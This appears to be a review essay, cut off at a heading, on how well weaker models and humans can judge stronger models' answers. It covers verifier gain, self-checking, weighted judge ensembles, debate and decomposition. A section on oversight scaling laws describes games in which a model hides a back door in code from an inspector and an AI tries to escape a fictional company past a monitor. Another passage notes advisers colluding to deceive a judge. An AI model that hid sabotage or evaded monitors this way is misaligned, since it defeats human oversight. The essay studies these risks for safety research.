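Suppose a generator writes 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones, or 54. If it rejects 80% of the 40 wrong answers, it accepts the other 8, and 54 of the 62 accepted answers (87%) are correct. If it rejects only half of the wrong answers, it accepts 20 of them, and the share that is correct falls to 73%. If it rejects 10% of them, 60% of the accepted answers are correct, the same as with no judge. The judge therefore improves on the generator only if it accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

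Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this improvement the "verifier gain". It is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct, so the three judges above have gains of 27, 13 and 0 percentage points. To test the measure, they had 12 models answer questions and retry until a judge accepted an answer, with at most ten attempts. Across all 144 pairings of solver and judge, the verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

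### Problem difficulty, generator strength and judge strength

Zhou and colleagues studied what determines the two rates in this example. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model attempted every problem 64 times. Each then judged a sample of answers from all 15 models, half of them correct where possible. The judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict and did not see the official solution.

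Judges recognised correct answers more often when the problem was easier, measured by how often the 15 models solved it. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong answers. This seems to be because judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five colours of ball. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The small model Qwen2.5-3B correctly put the chance that the bags end up identical at 1/3. GPT-4o, as the judge, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. When GPT-4o rejected correct answers to hard problems, its reasoning contained a mistake in solving the problem in 39% of cases.

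A judge that works this way loses the advantage of checking and can do worse than a coin flip. If a question has three options and the judge always picks the same wrong one, it rejects every correct answer because none matches its own. If the wrong answers are evenly split between the two wrong options, it also accepts half of those. Its true positive rate is then 0 and its true negative rate is 0.5, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 0.25. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 0.5 on their hardest ordinary-language problems.

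Stronger generators made errors that were harder to detect. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so the gap did not arise because strong models fail only on hard problems. Weak models more often contradict themselves or make basic arithmetic mistakes. When asked for the chance that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted those cases as even and concluded that the sum is always even. The stronger models' mistakes tended to come early and lead to a coherent but wrong solution.

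This is the most worrying result for oversight, because the judge adds little just when the generator has become good enough for people to rely on it. Suppose a strong generator is right 90% of the time, and the judge accepts all its correct answers but rejects only 17% of the wrong ones. Then 91.6% of the accepted answers are correct, an improvement of less than two percentage points.

A judge's solving ability mattered most on problems of medium difficulty, where better solvers were steadily better judges. On hard mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65, even for judges that were better solvers. This is above chance, so judges could sometimes check answers to problems they usually failed to solve. On the easiest problems, two judges that both solved nearly everything could differ by 0.1 in balanced accuracy, perhaps because one was better at spotting subtle mistakes in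 other models' work.

With a strong generator, a weak judge (Qwen2.5-7B) could therefore do almost as well as a strong one (GPT-4o), but this was because neither helped much.

### Do newer models follow the same pattern?

Zhou and colleagues tested mostly models from 2024, and the rest are also several generations old. They repeated parts of the study with the larger Qwen3-235B and with two Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. Problem difficulty still affected how well the models recognized correct answers, and generator strength still affected how well they caught wrong ones. Unlike the others, the reasoning models also became better at catching errors as problems got easier.

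*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with stronger generators. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent competition problems, mostly proofs. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three at solving the problems, and every judge caught its errors most easily, as expected from the earlier study.

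Weaker judges failed by accepting almost everything. GPT-5 accepted about 94% of the sound steps and rejected about 79% of the faulty ones, while Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% and rejected only about 10%. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a general claim at only one point, and a judge with 36 billion parameters accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

Some small judges did much better. In judging whether a solution contained any faulty step, gpt-oss-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, achieved a balanced accuracy of 84%, compared with 90% for GPT-5. So a judge can be useful without matching the best generators, but size alone is a poor guide to which judges will be useful.

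The most recent evidence is from *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 888 model-written proofs at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Mathematicians with PhD-level training decided which proofs were valid. The paper also measured how often each model could prove such results itself.

| Judge | Undergraduate problems it proved | Valid proofs it accepted | Invalid proofs it rejected |
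|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 proved almost three times as many results as gpt-oss-120b but was no better at rejecting invalid proofs. But across 11 model configurations tested on a shared set of harder problems, better provers tended to reject more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 means identical rankings). They also tended to accept fewer valid proofs. Nearly all of the 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected had only trivial faults, such as skipping a step that mathematicians conventionally omit.

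A judge can also reach the correct verdict on an invalid proof without finding the actual error. When Kong and colleagues required the judge to identify the error, the average share of invalid proofs it caught fell by 12 percentage points. This matters if someone plans to use the judge's objections to repair the proof or to convince a person that the proof is wrong.

The best evidence that a judge can check work beyond its own ability comes from a model that Kong and colleagues trained to judge proofs. They started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which proved 27% of the undergraduate problems and 17% of the harder ones. They trained it on about 2,000 expert assessments and 1,200 repaired proofs, and rewarded it for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts. On 94 proofs held out from training, it accepted 79% of the valid ones and rejected 85% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, a far stronger prover,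 accepted 63% of the valid proofs and rejected 80% of the invalid ones.

The weaker judge succeeded here, but its success depended on experts who could already assess the proofs. Kong and colleagues describe the result as generalisation to unseen proofs, which is an easier test than generalisation to unseen problems. The result doesn't show that the same training would work on mathematics the experts couldn't follow.

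### Checking one's own work

Pandit and colleagues also had the three generators check their own solutions. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. They conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving.

The comparison sets a low bar, however. If a model writes ten steps and seven are sound, a judge that accepts all ten is right about seven, matching the model's success at solving without finding a single error. Only accuracy above that level is evidence of checking. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted most steps whoever wrote them, so it would come close to that level without much skill. GPT-5's ability to reject faulty steps while accepting sound ones is better evidence, though it was measured on other models' solutions as well as its own.

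Lu and colleagues compared self-checking with checking other models' answers, across 37 models and nine benchmarks. Judges gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of models in the same family, and most from checking those of other families. Better solvers did not gain more from checking themselves, and they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family.

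The researchers suspect that recent models gain little because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A model with a small measured gap could therefore be able to check answers but have already done so while solving.

Lu and colleagues also found that the more a judge's solutions resembled the solver's, the more of the solver's wrong answers the judge accepted. They recommend choosing a judge that "thinks differently" from the solver. That seems sensible, but a strong judge's average over other families includes many weaker models, whose errors are easier to catch. Part of its gain may therefore come from judging weaker solvers rather than different ones.

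Checking helped more with mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles than with general knowledge and science questions. A judge can check a finished sudoku using only the grid and the rules, but checking the name of a capital city takes the same knowledge as supplying it.

### Recognising a fact before being able to recall it

Even for facts, though, a model's ability to recognize an answer can differ from its ability to recall it. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, so that no model could have already learned them. They trained eight open models from four families on sentences that stated the facts in different ways. At intervals, they tested whether each model could supply the missing name, confirm the correct name and reject a wrong one.

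All the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. A model can therefore verify a fact but fail to produce it, either because it has seen the fact too few times or because it has partly forgotten it. The loss, the usual measure of training progress, did not show when this gap opened or closed.

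Current commercial models showed a similar pattern. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked to check proposed scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the model's verdicts on the two claims are independent, it accepts Alice's claim and rejects Bob's 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), and does the reverse 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither, which shows that it cannot settle the dispute.

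The gap was small for stock prices, which the web covers heavily and models could mostly recall, and for older lottery numbers, which they could neither recall nor verify. More reasoning didn't close the gap. This may partly explain why Lu and colleagues found little benefit from checking factual answers, since checking would add little on a benchmark of facts that a model can either recall or not verify. The wrong answers also came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied them, while a model that checks itself has to reject a mistake it rated plausible enough to write.

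In their experiments, too, plausible mistakes were harder to reject. When they asked whether a song had held a certain place in the music charts in a given week, models were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that place a week earlier or later. When they trained a model on a new version of an invented fact, it stopped producing the old version but still confirmed both. A judge like this could approve an outdated claim that it would not make itself.

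An overseer still needs some exposure to a fact to recognise it. A weak judge may recognise a theorem it has read about even if it could not have recalled it, but it will not have read about a result that a stronger model has just discovered.

### Solving well and marking badly

If producing and checking are separate abilities, a model should also be able to solve a problem and still misjudge someone else's solution. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having four leading models score 224 handwritten exam answers from high-school students. The models should have had no trouble with the mathematics, and they were given the reference solution and a marking scheme.

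The best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave the same score as the expert only 38% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well, and was wrong by at least two marks on 29% of the answers. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two people agreed exactly on 82% and never differed by two marks or more.

The same judges did better when language models had written the answers. Gemini 3 Pro's average squared error was 1.24 on those answers and 2.96 on the students' work. Mao and colleagues found that the students' mistakes were more varied and harder for a language model to predict. Changing the answers' surface style did not eliminate the difference.

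Some of the disagreement was about how severely to penalise an error. This was the issue in 26 of the 64 cases where Gemini 3 Pro was wrong by two marks or more, and the judge often gave partial credit that the scheme did not allow. Clearer instructions might fix some of this. But the result is still a reason not to test a judge on one kind of writer and then trust it on another. A weak judge that does well on today's models could fail on a future model that makes unfamiliar mistakes.

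### Combining many weak judges

If no single judge is good enough, an overseer can consult several. Simply averaging their scores gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The first answer was right 68.4% of the time, and the answer with the highest average score from ten leading reward models was right 69.1% of the time.

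Their alternative, Weaver, which they first released in June 2025, gives more weight to better judges without needing many labelled answers:

1. Each of 33 judges and reward models scores every answer, and the program converts the scores into accept or reject.
2. The program discards judges whose verdicts carry little information.
3. It estimates how accurate the remaining judges are from how often they agree with one another.
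4. It uses these estimates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, and selects the answer with the highest probability.

Only about 1% of the questions need true labels, which the program uses to estimate what share of the answers are correct.

It may seem impossible to learn who is accurate without knowing the right answers. A simplified version shows how it works. Let pᵢ be the probability that judge i gives the right verdict, and let aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, so that a coin flip scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. If the judges make mistakes independently, then

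P(judges i and j agree) = (1 + aᵢaⱼ) / 2

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, judges 1 and 3 on 58%, and judges 2 and 3 on 56%. The products of each pair's scores are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two products that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. If the judges are better than chance, a₁ is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for judge 2 and 60% for judge 3.

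These figures determine how much each vote counts. If half of all answers are correct, a vote from judge 1 changes the odds by a factor of 9 (0.9/0.1), one from judge 2 by a factor of 4, and one from judge 3 by a factor of 1.5. When judge 1 accepts an answer and the other two reject it, the odds that it is correct are 9 / (4 × 1.5) = 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. A majority vote would have rejected it. The real method also estimates separate error rates for correct and wrong answers, and fits all the pairs of judges at once.

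Weaver selected a correct answer for 87.7% of questions, compared with 72.2% for choosing the most common answer. At least one of the 100 answers was correct for 91.9% of questions, so Weaver fell 4.2 points short of perfect selection, while choosing the most common answer fell 19.7 points short. Weaver also did slightly better than o3-mini, a stronger model that answered each question once and scored 86.7%. However, three of the four tests are multiple choice, so some of the selected answers may have been right for the wrong reasons.

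Many of the judges in the experiment were about as large as the generator, so it did not quite test whether weak judges can oversee a stronger model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues came closer in a follow-up, where they trained a model with only 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy, and a model that small could hardly have answered the questions itself. But it learned from the larger judges' verdicts on the same kind of question, so it can't replace them on a new kind of task.

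### When the judges share a mistake

The agreement method fails if judges make the same mistakes. Suppose judge 2 is now an exact copy of judge 3, so both are right 60% of the time and they always agree. Judge 1, still right 90% of the time, agrees with each of them on 58% of answers. Because the formula counts the copies' shared errors as evidence of accuracy, it gives them an estimated accuracy of 100% and judge 1 only 58%. The best judge then loses almost all its influence.

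Real judges' errors are partly correlated. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional judge helped less than the one before, which they attribute partly to biases that the judges share on hard questions. Models from different companies also share errors. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about stock prices, each was right more than 90% of the time, but they failed together more than twice as often as they would have by chance.

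Asking the same judge again helps even less. Kong and colleagues ran their trained judge eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight verdicts were favourable. A single run missed 23% of the invalid proofs. If the runs had been independent, fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000 would have passed all eight, but 15% did, so the judge evidently accepted some invalid proofs almost every time.

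Pandit and colleagues found something similar with gpt-oss-20B. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts barely improved the model's marking of individual steps, but letting the model reason longer before giving a single verdict improved its marking substantially.

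## Can a weak judge make use of a stronger critic?

A stronger model might find a mistake that several weak judges all miss, and tell them where to look. The judges then have to decide whether the objection is right, which may take much less skill than deciding whether the answer is right.

Elasky and colleagues give an example from a programming contest. Given a number of nodes and a total, a program must build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to that total, or report that no such tree exists. (A node's subtree is the node plus everything below it.) The submitted program accepted totals that were too small. A judge without a critic retraced the examples in the problem statement, added one trivial case, and approved the program. In the version with a critic, the critic objected that the smallest possible total for n nodes is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from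 the root. The judge confirmed this for three nodes, where the sizes are 3, 1 and 1, and could then see that the program would wrongly accept a total below 5 without understanding the rest of the code.

### Critique, consultancy and debate

In a critique, one model writes an answer, another assesses it once, and the judge reads both before ruling. Consultancy has a single adviser, who argues for an answer and may take questions from the judge, but nobody argues the other side. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, usually goes like this:

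1. Two equally capable models each receive a different answer to defend, and write an opening argument.
2. Each reads the other's argument and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
3. The judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

The hope is that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, because the opponent can expose any false claim. This may fail if a dishonest debater can hide the flaw in an argument too large to check.

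Researchers have mostly compared debate with consultancy, often assigning the adviser the right or wrong answer to defend at random. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider this baseline too easy to beat, since hearing both sides should obviously be better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. An alternative is open consultancy, in which the adviser picks the answer it will defend. But today's models are usually right, so a judge can score well by believing whatever it hears, without providing any oversight.

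One proposal is to score methods such as debate and consultancy by how much they reward an adviser for telling the truth. If a judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 after an adviser argues for it, and the wrong answer 0.6 after an adviser argues for that, the reward for truth is ln(0.8) − ln(0.6), or about 0.29. In a small test with 100 school mathematics questions, debate rewarded truth the most. Consultancy did worse than giving the judge no adviser, and extra turns made no clear difference to either method.

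Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. In several experiments, the judge answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debate made judges more accurate in this setting. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues tested weak judges on subjects such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate showed smaller gains over consultancy and did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Elasky and colleagues take this difference to mean that some of the earlier gains came from debaters passing on evidence, not from better checking. Someone overseeing a long proof already has all the evidence and needs help understanding it.

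### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues therefore showed the judge the whole problem. Their critic was allowed to agree with the answer, so no model had to argue against its own assessment. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

They scored judges by macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", the F1 score is

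F1 = 2·hits / (2·hits + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Like balanced accuracy, it is low for a judge that accepts every answer: 0.44 if 80% of the answers are correct.

| Debater and judge (share of tasks each solves alone) | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%), Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Code | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% |
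| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%), Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (61%), Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%), gpt-oss-20B (59%) | Code | +1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65%), Qwen3-4B (52%) | Code | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges, mainly by making them accept fewer wrong answers. The changes for the other two judges could be due to chance, though the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points. The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt that did not tell the judge to distrust the proposer, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did better in consultancy, and its gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

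Consultancy itself caused some of the wrong answers that debate removed, because its one-sided arguments made some judges more trusting. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it accepted wrong answers in 16.0% of cases, slightly fewer than with debate, but it rejected right answers in 21.0% of cases, compared with 0.8% with debate. Compared with seeing only the answer, the critic mainly helped this judge confirm good solutions.

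Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. For the three judges that debate helped, the verdict after the full debate matched the verdict after the critic's opening statement in 94% to 99% of cases. For the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but macro-F1 did not improve. A developer who only needs a verdict could therefore stop after one critique, although the experiment doesn't show whether rebuttals are useful in training.

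More text alone does not explain the gains, at least on code. When a second adviser independently wrote and defended its own answer, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did not clearly improve and Qwen3-4B got worse.

### Checking the objection

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at classifying answers than the judge is without a critique, and the judge must test the critic's objection instead of taking it on trust.

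The generation-verification gap was a poor predictor of whether a judge would gain from a critic. All the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two whose judges gained nothing. In those two pairs, the critic had little or no advantage over the judge. The gpt-oss critic classified answers slightly worse than its judge did, and the critic paired with Qwen3-4B was only 0.7 points better.

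Those two judges also checked less once a critic was present. Claude Opus reviewed a sample of transcripts and recorded whether the judge had checked anything itself. When gpt-oss-20B reached the right verdict, it had checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The three judges that gained from debate nearly always checked.

In one case, gpt-oss-20B judged a program that printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right output was 1. The critic pointed to this input but misstated what the program printed. The judge replied with a table in which it wrongly claimed that the program handled 0 as a special case, and it approved the program with 99% confidence. Running the program on that input would have shown that it was wrong.

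Checking matters because critics make mistakes too. On code, they rejected a correct program in 3% to 11% of all cases, sometimes after tracing it wrongly. One critic skipped a line that updated a counter, and repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out. False objections were rarer on the puzzles (under 2%), perhaps because a made-up rule has to fit several worked examples.

The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish the two conditions. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so the comparison cannot show whether each is necessary. Even if the gpt-oss judge had checked every objection, it might have gained little from a critic no better than itself. The pairs that gained were also the most capable, so their greater capability could explain the result instead.

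A follow-up gives better evidence that the critic has to be stronger than the judge. The researchers kept the Qwen3.5-122B transcripts but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model. Macro-F1 with consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while macro-F1 with debate hardly changed, at 0.84. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge did better without it.

There is less evidence that the judge's checking protects against a bad critic. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so a judge that copied the critic would have scored about as well. Checking should matter most when a critic tries to mislead, but these critics were free to give their own assessments.

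### People who already know the model's answer

A human judge may also start with a belief about who is right, and people tend to favour information that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias). In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, each with two possible answers. They answered alone, talked to GPT-3.5, then answered again. The model's answers were right on three of the four questions. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's answer.

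Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is close to a one-round debate. This had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but people who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and did better on questions where that answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so it is weaker evidence. They note that Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern with model judges, with debate helping when the overseen model was wrong and hurting when it was right.

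The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. One group also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. This group scored 73%, and the group without the list scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would help a non-expert.

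After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of a group that earned $15 for each correct answer. The result fits confirmation bias, since someone who confirms a few true details may come to trust a false conclusion. But misleading search results could have had the same effect on people with no prior belief. Ten people who researched the questions without any AI help also scored 73%, which suggests that seeing the model's answer did little to help the others. Two of the ten outscored all 106 people in the main experiment.

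Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. On factual questions, participants did worse when the conversation went beyond one exchange. Their success may therefore have come from answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy will stop working once the model knows everything its overseers know.

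Hiding the model's answer would not always prevent the bias. Someone judging whether a model is aligned can guess what the model would say about itself, and may already be inclined to believe it.

### Human and model judges compared

Human judges did benefit from debate in an experiment reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The experiment covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Each judge chose between a true and a false claim, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed.

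Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing would get 50%, so more than half of that gain could have come from people giving up false beliefs without being able to tell who was right. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. With a single adviser assigned to one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

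Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be chance. These judges started with far more right answers than the people did, so there were more for a persuasive but wrong argument to overturn. The debates were also about facts, and a judge without access to sources can do little to test a factual objection. The judges that gained in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, could trace a program or compare grids.

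### Advisers who may concede

Debaters with fixed positions have to keep arguing even when they can see that the other side is right. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let them change their minds. Two advisers who start with different answers look for the crux, the specific premise or step they disagree on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and they continue until they agree or run out of turns. The judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

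On three sets of expert-level questions, judges weaker than the advisers were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. Much of a gain like this can come from the advisers. Suppose the advisers agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 20%, and still disagree in 30%. A judge that accepts every agreement and otherwise flips a coin would be right 65% of the time without evaluating any arguments. In a standard debate, where the advisers never agree, the same judge would be right 50% of the time.

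Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are competent and follow their instructions honestly. If so, the method is a good way to get answers from experts who disagree. But it offers little protection against two advisers who share a mistake or cooperate to deceive the judge, because the discussion would end once they agreed.

### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the overseen model pulls ahead. They had 14 language models play four games against one another, with one side as the overseer and the other trying to defeat it:

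- In debate, the judge tries to choose the right answer and the debaters try to persuade it.
- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer.
- In the back-door game, one model hides malicious behaviour in a program and another inspects the code.
- In the wargame, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company, and a third model decides what happens.

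The researchers used the results to give each model two Elo ratings, one as an overseer and one as an opponent. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

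In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge, presumably because the two debaters' improvements cancel out. The back-door game was less favourable to the inspectors, since the attackers' ratings rose faster with ability than theirs did. However, stronger attackers gained only by producing a working back door more often, and their working back doors were no harder to detect.

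The fitted lines predict that oversight of a model 400 points more capable than the overseer would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% for back doors and 9.4% in the wargame. These rates fall further as the gap widens. The estimates already allow the overseer to work up through models of intermediate strength where that helps. Debate has by far the highest estimate, but a judge choosing at random would win half the time, whereas a random player would almost never win the other games.

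These percentages are rough. The strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart, so the researchers never directly observed a 400-point gap. The debates used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and the opponents were instructed to deceive.

Recchia and colleagues raise another objection to the finding that better judges do better in debate. The questions stayed equally hard, so stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. The follow-up by Elasky and colleagues shows that this can happen, since their stronger judge improved far more without a critic than with one. A better test would make the questions harder as the debaters became more capable, so the judge could never rely on its own knowledge.

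## Do judgments of the parts add up to a judgment of the whole?

A critic directs the judge to one place in an answer. Decomposition splits the whole judgment in advance into questions small enough for the judge to answer, then combines the replies. It can fail because the judge gets some of the small questions wrong, or because even correct replies may not settle the large one.

### From splitting work to splitting judgments

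The idea began as a way to produce difficult work. Ought, a non-profit, studied factored cognition, in which many workers each do a small, mostly independent piece of a task without knowing the overall plan. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course on AI safety, gives the example of a theoretical physics question that a layperson could not answer in 15 minutes. The layperson might do better with 100 assistants who each research one part for 15 minutes. If every assistant also had 100 assistants, 10,000 more people would contribute 2,500 hours of work, with nobody working more than 15 minutes.

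In 2018, Christiano and colleagues turned this into a training method called iterated distillation and amplification:

1. A person splits a question into parts, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the answers.
2. Developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly.
3. The new model becomes the assistant for the next round.

In one early experiment, a model learned to find the shortest path between two points in a network, although its training signal covered only small steps, such as joining two paths into a longer one. OpenAI later applied recursive splitting to books. A model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could use the chapter summaries to judge the result without reading the book, but a summary built this way may miss the overall plot.

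Nobody knows how much difficult work can be split like this. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a large team of amateur chess players, even though strong players coordinated them. But an overseer only has to split the checking, because the generator has already done the work.

One way to split the checking is to judge each step of the reasoning. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, explain that this can catch an answer that is right for the wrong reason. Another way is to use a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for a good answer. In the most finely divided rubrics, often called checklists, every criterion is a yes-or-no question.

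### How small errors combine

Suppose a correct solution has 20 steps, and the judge wrongly flags each step 5% of the time. If the errors are independent and one flag is enough to reject the solution, the judge accepts it with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A judge that judges 95% of the steps correctly would therefore reject about 64% of correct 20-step solutions.

One remedy is to accept a solution even if the judge flags one or two of its steps. The table shows the effect, assuming that a flawed solution contains one faulty step and that the judge flags this step 80% of the time.

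| Flags tolerated | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 8% |
| 1 | 74% | 45% |
| 2 | 92% | 79% |

Tolerating one flag doubles the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, but the judge also accepts six times as many flawed ones. Balanced accuracy is 64% whether the judge tolerates no flags or one, and it falls to 57% when the judge tolerates two.

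A better rule would be to check flagged steps again and reject a solution only if the judge flags the same step twice. The judge would then accept 95% of correct solutions and 34% of flawed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. These figures hold only if the second check is independent of the first, but a judge often repeats its own mistakes, as Kong and colleagues found with proofs.

The figures also change if the judge's errors on different steps are dependent. Suppose the judge wrongly flags every step in the 5% of correct solutions whose notation confuses it, and no other sound steps. It still flags 5% of sound steps overall, but it rejects only 5% of correct solutions instead of 64%.

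A judge is more likely to miss every error in a solution when its misses are correlated. Suppose a solution has three faulty steps and the judge misses each one 40% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three go undetected in 6% of cases. If the three steps rest on one misunderstanding, so that the judge catches either all of them or none, the figure is 40%. The error rate for single steps is therefore not enough to calculate how reliable the combined verdict is.

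Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, measured how much the rule for combining checklist answers matters. They built 12 artificial cloud-computing environments with planted security weaknesses, so they knew which reports on them were correct and complete. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a checklist for each environment, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 applied it. Only 5.6% of correct reports passed when every check had to be met, compared with 69.4% when the same answers were used but one "No" was allowed.

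Multiplying the pass rates of the individual checks, as if they were independent, gave a figure within two percentage points of the actual share of correct reports that passed every check. This is only a weak test of independence, because under many of the rubrics nearly all or almost none of the correct reports passed, and in those cases dependence between checks would make little difference.

Decomposition can also do worse than direct grading. Asgari and colleagues took 160 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked claims that the source text did not support. With no checklist, the judge accepted 81% of the faithful answers and rejected 88% of the unfaithful ones. With ten general checks, it accepted 41% of the faithful answers and rejected 95% of the unfaithful ones. Three checks did about as well as none. When the judge read the ten checks as one paragraph and gave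 a single verdict, it accepted 75% of the faithful answers, probably because one borderline inference was no longer enough to fail an otherwise sound answer.

### One criterion at a time

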